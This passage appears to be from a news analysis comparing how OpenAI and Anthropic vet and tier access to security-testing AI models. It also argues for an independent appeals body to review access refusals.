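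OpenAI says it does not think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to rely on objective criteria and automated identity checks, and says that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee access. One of its researchers, Fouad Matin, told Axios that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity. However, OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity community, which is a matter of opinion.

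Anthropic defended its early restrictions by saying that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It has since made refusal less of a setback. Applicants for a higher tier get a lower one while they wait if they qualify for it, and those who are refused can keep using Anthropic's public models and reapply after seven days. The company has also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. It lists the evidence it accepts, so applicants have a clearer idea of what to prove than they do under OpenAI's broad criteria, but meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval.

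An independent appeals body would address more of the criticism. It could examine confidential evidence without revealing to criminals how the checks work, and publish how often it overruled the provider. It would also strengthen deterrence. If a company exceeds its limit of Red Team users, Anthropic suspends access in all of the company's workspaces until it is back within the limit. A tester who can lose her tools through a colleague's mistake has a good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, which weakens the provider's leverage.
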